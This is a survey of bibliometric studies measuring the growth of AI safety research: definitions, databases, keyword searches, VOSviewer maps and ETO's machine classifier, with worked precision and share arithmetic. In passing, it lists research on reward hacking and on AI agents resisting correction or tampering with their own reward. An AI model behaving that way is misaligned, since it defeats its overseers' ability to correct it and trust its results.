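# Bibliometric and Citation Studies of the Growth of AI Safety Research

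## What these studies measure and where their data come from

Bibliometrics examines how many papers a field produces, who writes them and which earlier papers they cite. Since 2020 researchers have applied its methods to AI safety, the field that works on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend without causing harm. They ask how fast the field is growing, how large it is compared with the rest of AI research, which countries and institutions lead it, and how closely its members are connected to neighbouring fields. Much of the difference in their answers comes from what each study counts as safety research and where it looks for papers.

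"AI safety research" has a broad sense and a narrow one. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, notes that no authoritative definition exists and uses the broad sense, which covers any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real use with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or malicious), explainability and unwanted bias. The narrow sense covers misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) uses it because it matches the risks that trigger action under the leading AI companies' safety policies. A paper on protecting a traffic-sign recogniser against doctored images is safety research in the broad sense, but Silva and Oduro would classify it as reliability research.

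AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and values people intend. The UK's AI Security Institute treats it as one part of the wider safety problem. AI ethics research studies harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety to philosophers who worried about human extinction, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Where safety ends and ethics begins depends on the definitions used. Social bias in a chatbot counts as safety in the broad sense, but Silva and Oduro classify a paper on it as ethics unless the paper treats the bias mainly as a problem of highly capable models.

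### The basic measures

Studies use the publication count, the number of safety papers in a period, as a proxy for the volume of work. It counts a short commentary the same as a result that redirects the field. The problem is worse when the items are of different kinds. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts 59 blog posts from OpenAI and 86 from Anthropic alongside 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, and its author calls treating such different items equally the biggest fault of the analysis.

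On ETO's *AI safety* page, an article counts for every country where at least one author's organisation is based. A paper by a team from Boston and Beijing therefore counts once for the United States and once for China, so national shares can add up to more than 100%. An article with no information about its authors' organisations counts for no country.

The growth rate compares the number of papers at the end of a period with the number at the start, but it doesn't show how large a topic is. A topic that goes from 5 papers to 50 has grown by 900%, while one that goes from 5,000 to 10,000 has grown by only 100%, though it has added more than a hundred times as many papers.

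Growth in safety research also has to be compared with growth in AI research as a whole, which has been rapid. The ten conferences that Silva and Oduro examined accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so a topic that kept pace would have nearly tripled its count. They therefore report the safety share, which is the number of safety papers divided by the number of all papers in the same corpus and period. The share doesn't show volume, because the number of papers on a topic can rise every year while its share falls. It also depends on which other papers the corpus includes.

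A citation count is the number of later papers that list a given paper among their references. It is used to measure how much other researchers draw on the paper, but they may also cite it to criticize it or out of courtesy, and all these citations count equally. A co-authorship link joins two researchers who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller prefer these links to citations for studying how separate two communities are because, they argue, co-authors have taken part in each other's research. They concede that the links miss the influence researchers have on those who only read their work. A safety researcher who has learned a great deal from ethics papers but never written a paper with an ethicist looks completely isolated from ethicists on this measure.

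### Corpus, classifier, precision and recall

Every study begins with a corpus, the set of papers searched for safety research. When the corpus is too large to read by hand, researchers use a classifier, a program that labels each paper as safety research or not, usually from its title and abstract. Single words are a poor guide because, as Silva and Oduro note, "alignment" can refer to lining up images and "bias" to a statistical quantity.

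Two numbers describe how well a classifier does. Precision is the fraction of papers labelled safety that really are safety papers under the study's definition. Recall is the fraction of all true safety papers that the classifier finds. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 papers, 50 of them on safety. The classifier labels 60 papers as safety and is right about 40. Its precision is 40/60, or 67%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%. The study reports a safety share of 6% where the true share is 5%. In general:

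reported count = true count × recall ÷ precision

Wrongly included papers offset missed ones, so a total can be accurate even when the list of papers contains many mistakes.

Trends are more sensitive to classification errors. If the same classifier is applied to an earlier year in which only 5 of 1,000 papers were on safety, and its error rates are unchanged, it finds 4 of the 5 and wrongly labels about 21 of the other 995 as safety papers. The study then reports 25 papers, and precision drops to 16%. Between the two years, the reported count grows by a factor of 2.4, from 25 to 60, while the true number grows tenfold. Precision measured on a sample with many safety papers therefore does not carry over to years when such papers were scarce. It also does not carry over from one definition to another, because a fairness paper that is correctly included under the broad definition is usually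 an error under the narrow one.

### The databases and their gaps

Scopus is a commercial database of selected journals, books and conference proceedings, owned by the publisher Elsevier. *The open access coverage of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science* (2024) describes an earlier comparison with a large directory of periodicals, in which Scopus and its rival Web of Science over-represented natural science, engineering, biomedicine and English-language journals and under-represented the social sciences and humanities. Counts of AI research based on Scopus therefore probably underestimate work on ethics and governance more than work on technical safety.

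OpenAlex, which a paper of the same name (2022) introduced as a fully open index of scholarly works, is free and far larger, but its records are patchy. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) used a snapshot of 155 million papers and found the names of many computer science conferences and journals missing or muddled, which makes it hard to do things like collect every paper from one conference. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) reports that many works lack their authors' affiliations and that OpenAlex indexes fewer references than Scopus.

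The effect of the missing references is less clear. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) reports that, in a small sample of 30 publications from one region checked by hand, OpenAlex lacked an average of 30% of each publication's references. Of the missing references, 44% pointed to works already in OpenAlex. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) found OpenAlex about level with the two commercial databases, but only for newer records that all three contain. Both findings can hold if most of the gaps are outside that shared set. Preprints and some conference papers are also outside it, which is a reason for caution in citation studies of AI safety.

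Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, combines public and licensed data with text that programs extract from PDF files. According to *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2023), the database holds more than 200 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links. It covers AI well. In *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), a study of language-processing research, 97% of the authors had a Semantic Scholar identifier, while 23% had one from DBLP. Extraction is its main weakness, because a program can misread a PDF or match a reference to the wrong paper.

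DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists papers by author and venue but doesn't include the abstracts that a classifier needs. Roytburg and Miller took 49,725 records for seven conferences from DBLP, then looked for the abstracts in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and OpenReview, a website where conferences run their reviewing. They found 97.7% of them. About 800 of the papers still missing abstracts were from NeurIPS, one of the three large machine learning conferences along with ICML and ICLR.

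Other researchers take papers directly from the conference proceedings. Silva and Oduro did this and had to drop only 54 of 69,344 papers because they lacked a usable abstract. But their corpus leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, as well as the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Proceedings are also hard to link to other data, because papers from the general machine learning conferences often lack a DOI, the permanent code that most databases use to identify a publication.

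arXiv is the server where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post preprints, papers that may not yet have passed peer review. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counts 2.8 million papers there and needs eleven subject categories to mark out machine learning. Even so, arXiv does not contain everything that the conferences publish. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found an arXiv identifier for about 80% of the NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML papers of 2022–2024 in Semantic Scholar. Roytburg and Miller left arXiv out. They objected that preprints have not been through review, that a study could count the same work once as a preprint and again as a conference paper, and that nobody could search all of arXiv for relevant work without following links between papers, which would distort a study of those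 very links.

Several of these sources have weak data on authors' affiliations, which every ranking of countries and institutions depends on. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a database that lists institutions for 74% of NeurIPS papers, 70% of ICML papers and only 35% of papers from ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The database's builders rank institutions using only conferences with coverage above 50%.

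Merging databases fills some of the gaps. ETO combines OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, arXiv and two other sources into a corpus of more than 280 million articles. ETO's *Documentation* states that 51% of these articles still have no abstract and 21% have no author. Many Chinese journals are also missing, because ETO and other organisations outside China have lost access to the databases that include them.

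### Where safety researchers publish

None of these sources lists safety research separately. arXiv has no category for it, and no single journal covers the whole field. *The Alignment Journal* is meant to cover part of it. Its editors began inviting selected authors to submit papers in 2026 and announced that submissions would open to everyone in October. They want mainly theoretical work and will reject benchmark papers and most studies that only report what a model can do. For now, they are also unlikely to review work on governance or ethics. A count of the journal's articles would therefore miss most of what the other studies call safety research.

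Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, the journal's managing editors, argue in *An Alignment Journal* that peer review in alignment is fragmented. They also argue that some foundational work is too careful for a blog post but poorly suited to machine learning conferences, which favor papers that raise a score on a known benchmark. Some of that work appears on online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and several of the journal's senior editors list their profiles on those forums next to their Google Scholar pages. The large databases do not index forum posts as papers, so Kirchner and colleagues had to build their own corpus to include them.

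Companies publish research as blog posts and technical reports, often without submitting it to a journal or conference. Other research appears at workshops, the smaller meetings attached to large conferences, and counts of main-conference papers exclude it. ICLR's *Downloads 2026* page lists 40 events, including workshops on the safety and security of AI agents and on fairness in alignment methods.

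Research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, is spread across several types of publication. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies, including 40 journal articles, 35 arXiv preprints, 31 conference papers and a few other items. A corpus limited to conference papers would have included little more than a quarter of them. The reviewers then added seven papers by hand because the databases did not index them or because they used older terms.

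The topics within the field also change. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety topic and is now a standard step in building chatbots. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 arXiv papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Whether the later papers are still safety research depends on how the field is defined, and a count that includes them will show far steeper growth.

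### Why the latest years look thin

New papers have few citations because researchers need time to read them and publish papers that cite them, and databases need time to index those later papers. Raw citation counts therefore favour older papers. Because so many papers in a fast-growing field are recent, raw counts also make the field look weak compared with an established one. ETO partly corrects for this by ranking each article against others from the same year.

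Publication counts have a similar delay. ETO warns that its data for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete. When Roytburg and Miller collected the papers for their study, the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML were not yet in the official record, so their last year of data is missing two of the largest conferences. The choice of publication date can also shift a trend. If an article has several dates, ETO uses the earliest, so a paper posted as a preprint in 2023 and presented at a conference in 2024 counts toward 2023 in ETO's data and toward 2024 in a study of proceedings.

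Counts for the most recent year can show a false decline because some of that year's papers have not yet been published. *Application of AI to formal methods* (2024), a review of a neighbouring field, found 51 papers for 2022 and 21 for 2023. The search took place in the last quarter of 2023, when some of that year's papers were still unpublished, and the review does not treat the drop as a trend. Silva and Oduro collected papers from 2026 but excluded them from the analysis because several of that year's proceedings had not yet appeared.

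## Hand-built bibliographies and keyword searches

No journal or arXiv category gathers AI safety research in one place, so the first researchers to study its growth had to assemble their own collections. Some searched databases for chosen words and phrases, while others read papers and decided one by one which to keep.

### The first counts

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers published from 1985 to 2019. They included AI ethics and AI policy as well as technical safety, and wrote a separate query for each of 13 topics. The query for adversarial robustness was the phrase "adversarial examples", meaning inputs altered to fool a model. For value alignment, a paper had to contain "value alignment" or "alignment problem" together with "artificial" and "ethics". They adjusted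 the queries in Scopus until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, then ran the same queries in the other two databases. They did not measure recall, the share of all relevant papers that the queries found. They dropped the topic of verifiability because no query for it returned clean results.

They found that research increased markedly after 2015, with interpretability and explainability contributing most. Work on AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003 and much faster from 2010, while AI policy hardly existed as a research topic before 2018. Research on value alignment was growing strongly from a small base. Reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, was still a minor topic.

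The queries shaped some of these results. The fairness query required the word "ethics", so it would miss a technical paper on unbiased classifiers that never used the word. This may be why fairness seemed to grow only slightly. Papers on superintelligence and existential risk counted towards AI ethics because those terms were in the ethics query. For every topic except privacy, Juric and colleagues searched all the fields of each record, which in Scopus include the reference list, so a paper could match because of the titles it cited. Their collection does seem to include a lot of ordinary applied machine learning. *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the technical papers than any other journal (249), and 929 papers had fuzzy systems, an older technique for reasoning with imprecise categories, as a keyword.

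They also did not compare the rise with growth in AI research as a whole. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that publication sped up after 2015 in all five subfields it examined. Safety papers may therefore have increased no faster than AI papers generally.

Riedel and Deibel (2020) built the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* by hand to help donors judge organisations that work on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They asked 17 organisations, including DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for lists of their research, and went through the references of review articles. They collected about 360 papers from 2016 to 2020, aiming for complete coverage, and about 570 other items with patchier coverage, including older papers, papers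 from other organisations and blog posts.

Riedel and Deibel included a paper in their database only if it was motivated by the safety of transformative AI. They left out papers that would probably have been written without that concern, which kept the many papers on adversarial examples from dominating the database. They did not require a paper to mention transformative AI, because they wanted to include researchers who avoid the subject for the sake of appearances.

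Motivation was hard to judge. A researcher commenting on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* post pointed to two robustness papers from the same year with the same first author. The database included the one with DeepMind co-authors but not the other, which had four times as many citations. The commenter argued that judging motivation in practice means judging an organisation's branding, and that this would hurt junior researchers most. Riedel replied that both papers were borderline and that, given his limited time, he would rather exclude such cases everywhere. Excluding all borderline papers removes the bias towards well-known organisations, but also a good deal of robustness research that many safety researchers consider relevant.

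In the database, the number of technical safety papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. When Riedel and Deibel included papers from everyone else, the fall was smaller, from 92 to 82, and when they also added blog posts, the total rose from 125 to 161. These totals are small enough that about two dozen papers can determine whether the field appears to be growing. Slow reporting by the organisations could explain some missing papers, but it should also have reduced the number of governance and forecasting papers, which did not fall. The dating rule should have favoured 2020, because it moved preprints to the year of their formal publication. Riedel and Deibel found no convincing explanation and warned against drawing strong conclusions.

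They had more than 1,500 candidates to classify and were doing this as a side project. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a later database, used a language model to read the papers instead.

### Counting one phrase

In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) used a much simpler query. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" and found 608 documents, dated from 1995 to June 2025.

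Their main result is that 81.58% of these documents appeared in the last five years, which their yearly figures show to mean 2021 to June 2025. Including 2020 raises the share to 87.83%. They describe growth as rapid from 2020 onwards, but the yearly counts suggest that it sped up later. Scopus had 38 matching documents for 2020, 47 for 2021, 45 for 2022, 86 for 2023 and 198 for 2024, plus 120 for the first half of 2025. Silva and Oduro found a similarly late increase at the ten conferences they studied, where safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024.

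The collection should be treated with some caution. Azmi and colleagues write that they kept only original, peer-reviewed work, yet 28 of the 608 items are notes, editorials, a letter, an erratum or "conference reviews", which are Scopus records for whole volumes of proceedings. The text gives a total of 6,071 citations, but the table gives 3,971, which fits their average of 6.53 citations per paper. The 20 most cited documents include a review of methods for estimating the charge and condition of aircraft batteries, which the search presumably picked up because its abstract or keywords contain one of the two phrases.

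They also conclude that the field is mainly technical, and their data support this more strongly than the 40% they report for computer science suggests. That figure is a share of all subject labels, and Scopus can give one paper several. Of the 608 papers, 455 (75%) are labeled computer science, while 77 (about 13%) are labeled social sciences and the same number humanities.

### Keyword co-occurrence maps

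To see which topics go together, Azmi and colleagues used VOSviewer, a free program that draws maps of research fields. For a keyword map, the program first counts how many papers list each pair of keywords. It ignores rare keywords, and Azmi and colleagues set the minimum at five occurrences. Raw counts would make common keywords look close to everything, so VOSviewer adjusts for how often each keyword occurs:

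strength of a pair = papers with both keywords ÷ (papers with the first × papers with the second)

If 200 papers list "AI safety", 30 list "ethics" and 15 list both, the strength is 15 ÷ (200 × 30), or 0.0025. If 15 papers list "superintelligence", 20 list "value alignment" and 5 list both, the strength is 5 ÷ (15 × 20), or about 0.017. The second link is almost seven times as strong, even though its two keywords appear together in a third as many papers.

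The program then positions the keywords so that strongly linked ones tend to be close together. It multiplies the strength of each pair's link by the square of the distance between the two keywords and minimizes the sum of these products. It keeps the average distance between keywords fixed, because otherwise the best solution would put them all on the same spot. Only relative distances are meaningful on the finished map, not whether a keyword is on the left or at the top.

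Finally, VOSviewer sorts the keywords into clusters and gives each cluster a colour. It scores possible groupings and searches for the one with the highest score. Each pair of keywords in the same cluster adds to the score if their strength is above a set level and subtracts from it if their strength is below that level. Raising the level produces more and smaller clusters, so the number of clusters depends partly on the user's settings.

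The map from Azmi and colleagues groups ethics with AI governance and responsible AI. It strongly links existential risk, superintelligence and value alignment to each other, and adversarial attacks, robustness and cybersecurity represent the technical side. This is a plausible picture of the field, but the keywords behind it were untidy. Azmi and colleagues report merging synonyms, but their list of frequent keywords still has separate entries for "Reinforcement Learning" (66) and "Reinforcement Learnings" (38), and for "Machine Learning" (47) and "Machine-learning" (32). Splitting a topic this way makes it look smaller and can move it on the map. The list also includes "Article", with 26 occurrences, which looks more like a database label than a topic an author chose.

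The map also depends on the counting rule. Azmi and colleagues used full counting for keywords, which gives every pair of keywords in every paper the same weight. A paper with 5 keywords contributes 10 pairs and one with 20 contributes 190, so papers with long keyword lists have a large influence on the map. Fractional counting would reduce this influence by dividing a paper's weight among its pairs.

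### Searching widely, then reading

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, combined a broad search with reading by hand. On 1 November 2023, they searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers containing a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word related to a stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train", "operate" or "delete". After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following references from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of technical research problems.

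They then screened titles and abstracts and read the remaining papers in full. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, and papers too specific to one application to be useful elsewhere. This left 383 of the 2,783 candidates, or about 14%.

The search is hard to reproduce from its description. Scopus alone has 772,250 publications that match "machine learning", according to *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025), and words like "robust" and "model" are common in their abstracts. A query this broad should return far more than 2,666 papers, so the search was probably narrowed further in a way the methods section does not describe.

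Among the 383 papers, the number published each year had grown since 2016, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh attribute partly to the spread of deep learning. They sorted the papers by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted images. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents resisting correction or tampering with their own reward, and included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

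Their VOSviewer map uses terms from titles and abstracts instead of keywords. Each term counts once per paper, however often it appears, and has to reach a minimum frequency of ten. The map has four clusters:

- people and society, including trust and accountability
- safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error within limits
- supervised learning, mostly the robustness and accuracy of classifiers
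- adversarial attacks and defences against them

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see older safety practices in all four. Keeping a learning agent within limits resembles control engineering, for example, and defending a classifier against attack resembles cybersecurity. They conclude that AI safety belongs with technological safety in general and that equating it with existential risk is a mistake. They think equating the two excludes researchers who came to safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and turns people who doubt the existential scenarios against safety measures as a whole.

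Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, made the case to a policy audience. She reported that a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways of reducing risk. She also answered two objections. The first was that fixes for present systems will not work on a superintelligence. She replied that safety engineering has always advanced in increments, as aircraft inspection did over decades of learning from failures. The second was that talk of extinction attracts attention and money to important problems. She replied that such talk does harm once it crowds out other research or erodes public trust, and that visible short-term benefits can help sustain work on long-term risks.

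The 383 papers are good evidence that peer-reviewed research with a safety motive is varied, but weaker evidence of how much of the field is concerned with existential risk. The search term "robust" brings in many papers on robustness, though fewer than it would without the requirement of a stated safety motive. Much of the discussion of existential risk takes place in preprints and on forums such as LessWrong, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out the forums and most preprints. Concern about extinction can also motivate a paper that never mentions it. Riedel and Deibel designed their criteria with such papers in mind, but a count of explicit mentions misses them.

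### What the searches miss

The four collections cover different periods and use different rules, and their sizes reflect this.

| Study | Where the papers came from | Period | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | 13 topic queries in three databases | 1985–2019 | no total given; at least 3,052 |
| Riedel and Deibel | lists from 17 organisations and references in reviews, chosen by hand | mainly 2016–2020 | about 360, plus about 570 with patchy coverage |
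| Azmi and colleagues | two phrases in Scopus | 1995–June 2025 | 608 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | broad query in two databases, then reading | to November 2023 | 383 |

The minimum size of Juric and colleagues' collection is the number of its papers that list machine learning as a keyword. The collection is at least five times as large as Azmi and colleagues', even though it ends more than five years earlier, because Juric and colleagues searched for the field's topics while Azmi and colleagues searched for its name. Riedel and Deibel and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh each chose papers by reading them. Their collections are close in size but probably share few papers, because Riedel and Deibel rejected most work on robustness to noise and attacks, which is prominent among Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 383 papers. A later section covers how much definitions alone can change a count.

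All of these collections are tiny compared with AI research as a whole. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* used 203 keywords to find 5,193,154 AI publications in Scopus since 2000, more than 8,500 for every document that Azmi and colleagues found with two search phrases. Because the two searches differed so much in breadth, the ratio can't be used to estimate safety research's true share of AI publications.

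Many safety researchers do not use the phrase "AI safety". They write about jailbreaks, reward models or interpretability and assume that readers know why these matter. Azmi and colleagues' search for the phrase found 198 documents from 2024 in all of Scopus, while Silva and Oduro, using a narrow definition, found 580 safety papers from that year at only ten conferences. Over the entire period it covered, the phrase search found just 17 papers from NeurIPS.

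A phrase search also gives more weight to authors who use the phrase often, so a ranking of authors or institutions based on this search partly measures their choice of words. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, has 25 papers in the collection, while Google and DeepMind have seven each.

Older work is easy to miss for the same reason. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reports that its reviewers added seven influential or foundational papers by hand, several of which use older terms. Searches that miss early work make a field look younger than it is and its growth look steeper.

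A keyword search can also miss a paper that uses the phrase if the database doesn't include it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has the phrase in its title and is among the best-known papers in the field, but it is absent from Azmi and colleagues' list of the 20 most cited, probably because it is a preprint.

### New work or a new name

Growth in the use of a phrase can come from new research or from researchers giving a new name to work they were already doing. The two effects multiply:

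growth in the phrase count = growth in the research × growth in the share of papers that use the phrase

The count from Azmi and colleagues rose from 38 in 2020 to 198 in 2024, a factor of 5.2. They have no data on the share of relevant papers that use "AI safety" or "safe AI". If that share doubled over the period, the research grew by a factor of only 2.6. If it fell because newer terms replaced the old ones, the research grew faster than the count.

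The papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read show signs of relabelling. "Mechanistic interpretability", the study of how a model's internal parts produce its answers, became a popular term only recently, but researchers had worked on related methods since the rise of deep learning, often calling them explainable AI. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning used to present their work as a response to technical and computational problems, and now they also say that they want to align a machine's rewards with human goals. Stating that aim in an abstract can make a familiar kind of research appear in a search for safety papers.

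Silva and Oduro counted papers by subject instead of by a phrase and still found steep growth, from 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The growing popularity of the phrase "AI safety" cannot by itself explain that rise. But their method relies on titles and abstracts, so their count may still include familiar work that authors now describe differently.

If relabelling explained the whole rise in share, safety research would already have made up 6.4% of accepted papers in 2020, as it did in 2025. That would be about 445 of the 6,946 papers accepted in 2020, and Silva and Oduro's method would have to have missed about 410 of them. It may have missed some work on interpretability and reinforcement learning. But there was probably little research on the safety of chatbots and AI agents to miss, because few such systems existed in 2020.

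## Machine classification of the world's AI literature

A trained classifier can recognise a safety paper that never uses the phrase "AI safety", and it can process millions of abstracts. The largest count made with such a classifier comes from ETO, which built one for the Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research trends it launched in 2023. The classifier covers the AI articles in ETO's merged corpus of more than 280 million articles. The press reported ETO's finding that safety makes up only 2% of AI research. That figure is an average over six years, and ETO's growth rates imply that the share nearly doubled in that time.

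### What ETO counts as safety research

ETO uses the broad sense of safety research, which covers whether a system does its intended job in real use and how few harmful side effects it has. A system that does well in the laboratory may do worse in real use, where the data differ from its training data and some inputs may be malicious. Designers rarely write down what they intend, so ETO's annotators infer it. They assume, for example, that nobody designs a self-driving car to kill people or a credit-scoring program to discriminate illegally by race. Side effects count only if they follow directly from what the system does, so an article on how widespread AI might destabilise certain governments doesn't qualify.

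A list of rules of thumb goes with the definition. The main ones are:

| Normally counted | Normally not counted |
|---|---|
| robustness to malicious, noisy or unfamiliar inputs | most work on privacy-preserving machine learning |
| explainability | arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean |
| alignment with human values and intentions | research agendas |
| unwanted bias in systems or their training data | studies of AI research, including bibliometric ones |
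| monitoring, control and testing of systems in use | AI tools for safety problems in other fields, such as crime prevention |

Some of these distinctions are subtle. A paper arguing that utilitarianism is the best moral theory would probably not count, while a paper on making AI systems follow utilitarian values probably would. Work on AI governance can count if it affects how a deployed system behaves. Public policy research usually doesn't, because it tends to focus on AI developers' incentives rather than the systems themselves. Papers that mainly report benchmark gains are also less likely to qualify, and annotators exclude any article whose subject or relevance to AI is unclear.

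Taken literally, the rules exclude some well-known safety work. An annotator could reject *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a research agenda because it sets out problems for others to solve. But the definition is broad overall, and ETO warns that its figures may describe a different body of research from the one that people with a more specific idea of safety have in mind, such as those concerned mainly with long-term risks.

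### From hand labels to a classifier

ETO first identifies AI articles, then looks for safety research among them. On arXiv, authors tag their papers by subject and the site's editors correct the tags. ETO used these tags to train versions of SPECTER, a language model for scientific text, to identify papers on AI, computer vision, language processing and robotics from their titles and abstracts. It then ran these models on every article from 2010 onwards with an English title or abstract. ETO counts an article as AI if it gets any of the four tags, and excludes all other articles from safety research, even if they are relevant.

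This step also introduces errors. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) trained a rival classifier on labels from OpenAI's GPT models. It reached 82% accuracy, nine percentage points more than the arXiv-trained model. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, had preferred the arXiv-trained model after comparing it with several other methods, which it said missed more of the important conference papers and made far more errors on arXiv preprints. The total number of AI articles, the denominator of the safety share, is therefore also an estimate.

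For the safety classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety research or not. They took the articles from the AI articles in the corpus and from recent safety-related conferences, workshops and online collections. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them. Both groups had a written definition to work from, and their labels agreed 75% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two people labelling by coin toss would agree on about half the articles.

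To train on more articles than its staff could label, ETO used weak supervision, a technique that replaces careful hand labels with the combined votes of many rough rules. It worked in these steps:

1. ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the 2,806 labelled ones and divided them all into a development set (15%), a validation set (15%) and a training set (70%).
2. Using the development set, it wrote 83 rules, called labelling functions. Of these, 69 looked for particular words, patterns, venues or dates, and 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only functions with a precision of at least 74% on the development set.
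3. It ran the functions on all the articles and combined their votes into a "weak" label for each one. In the development set, an average of about five functions voted on each article, and they disagreed on roughly one article in ten.
4. It trained a classifier on the weak labels using logistic regression, a method that gives each feature of an article a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability.
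5. It tested the classifier on the validation set, then ran it on all the English-language AI articles in the corpus.

Suppose a paper's abstract mentions "adversarial examples" and "distribution shift", and the paper appeared at a workshop on reliable machine learning. Three functions might label it "safety", while a fourth, triggered by a phrase typical of benchmark papers, labels it "not safety". The resulting weak label would probably be "safety", even though no one has read the paper.

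ETO's labeling rules used publication year as one clue, reasoning that it would help separate safety work from unrelated work. This is a problem for measuring growth. If a recent date makes an article more likely to get a safety label, the classifier may learn to associate the vocabulary of recent papers with safety, and part of the measured growth would then come from the method. ETO does not report how large this effect is.

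### How accurate the classifier is

ETO reports a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% on the validation set. About one in four of the articles the classifier labelled as safety were about something else, and it missed about one in five of the actual safety articles. If both figures held for the whole literature, the errors would nearly cancel out, and a reported total of 30,000 safety articles would correspond to about 27,500 actual ones (30,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798).

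Safety seems harder to classify than other topics. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, report a precision of 80% for CSET's cybersecurity classifier, 86% for chip design and fabrication, and 88% for the development of large language models. For the last two topics they gave up on training a classifier and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarise each article and classify it from the summary. The safety classifier still uses the older method.

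The 73.1% probably doesn't hold for the whole literature, where safety papers are much rarer. ETO doesn't state how common they were in the validation set, but its other figures make it possible to work this out. It reports F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The classifier's F1 score is 76.3% for safety articles. The average of its F1 scores for safety and non-safety articles is 82.5%, so the non-safety score must be 88.7%. These numbers are consistent only if about 31% of the validation articles were on safety. Out of 1,000 validation articles, 309 would be on safety, and the classifier would find 247 of them. It would also mislabel 91 of the other 691 (13%) as safety articles.

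The error rate cannot be 13% across AI research as a whole. At that rate, the 1.2 million AI articles that ETO counted for 2017–2022 would produce over 150,000 false positives, five times the number of safety articles that ETO reported. The non-safety articles in the validation set must have been much closer to safety research than a typical AI paper, perhaps because many came from safety-related workshops. The real error rate is unclear. If it were 1%, about 12,000 of the 30,000 reported safety articles would be false positives and precision would be 60%. At 0.5%, precision would be 80%.

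The test was also small. If ETO spread the hand-labelled articles evenly across the three sets, about 420 were in the validation set. Chance alone could then shift both precision and recall by about seven percentage points in either direction.

### Three editions of the figures

ETO has published results for three overlapping six-year periods. *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017–2022, and *The state of global AI research* gives the matching figures for AI as a whole. *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018–2023. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduces the data for 2019–2024 without giving a worldwide safety total, but the Almanac's country tables make it possible to estimate one.

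| Period | Safety articles | Growth, first year to last | Safety share | All AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 2% | about 1.2 million |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | about 2% | not given |
| 2019–2024 | 55,000–57,500 (estimate) | not derivable from the country tables | about 3% (estimate) | 1.8–1.9 million (estimate) |

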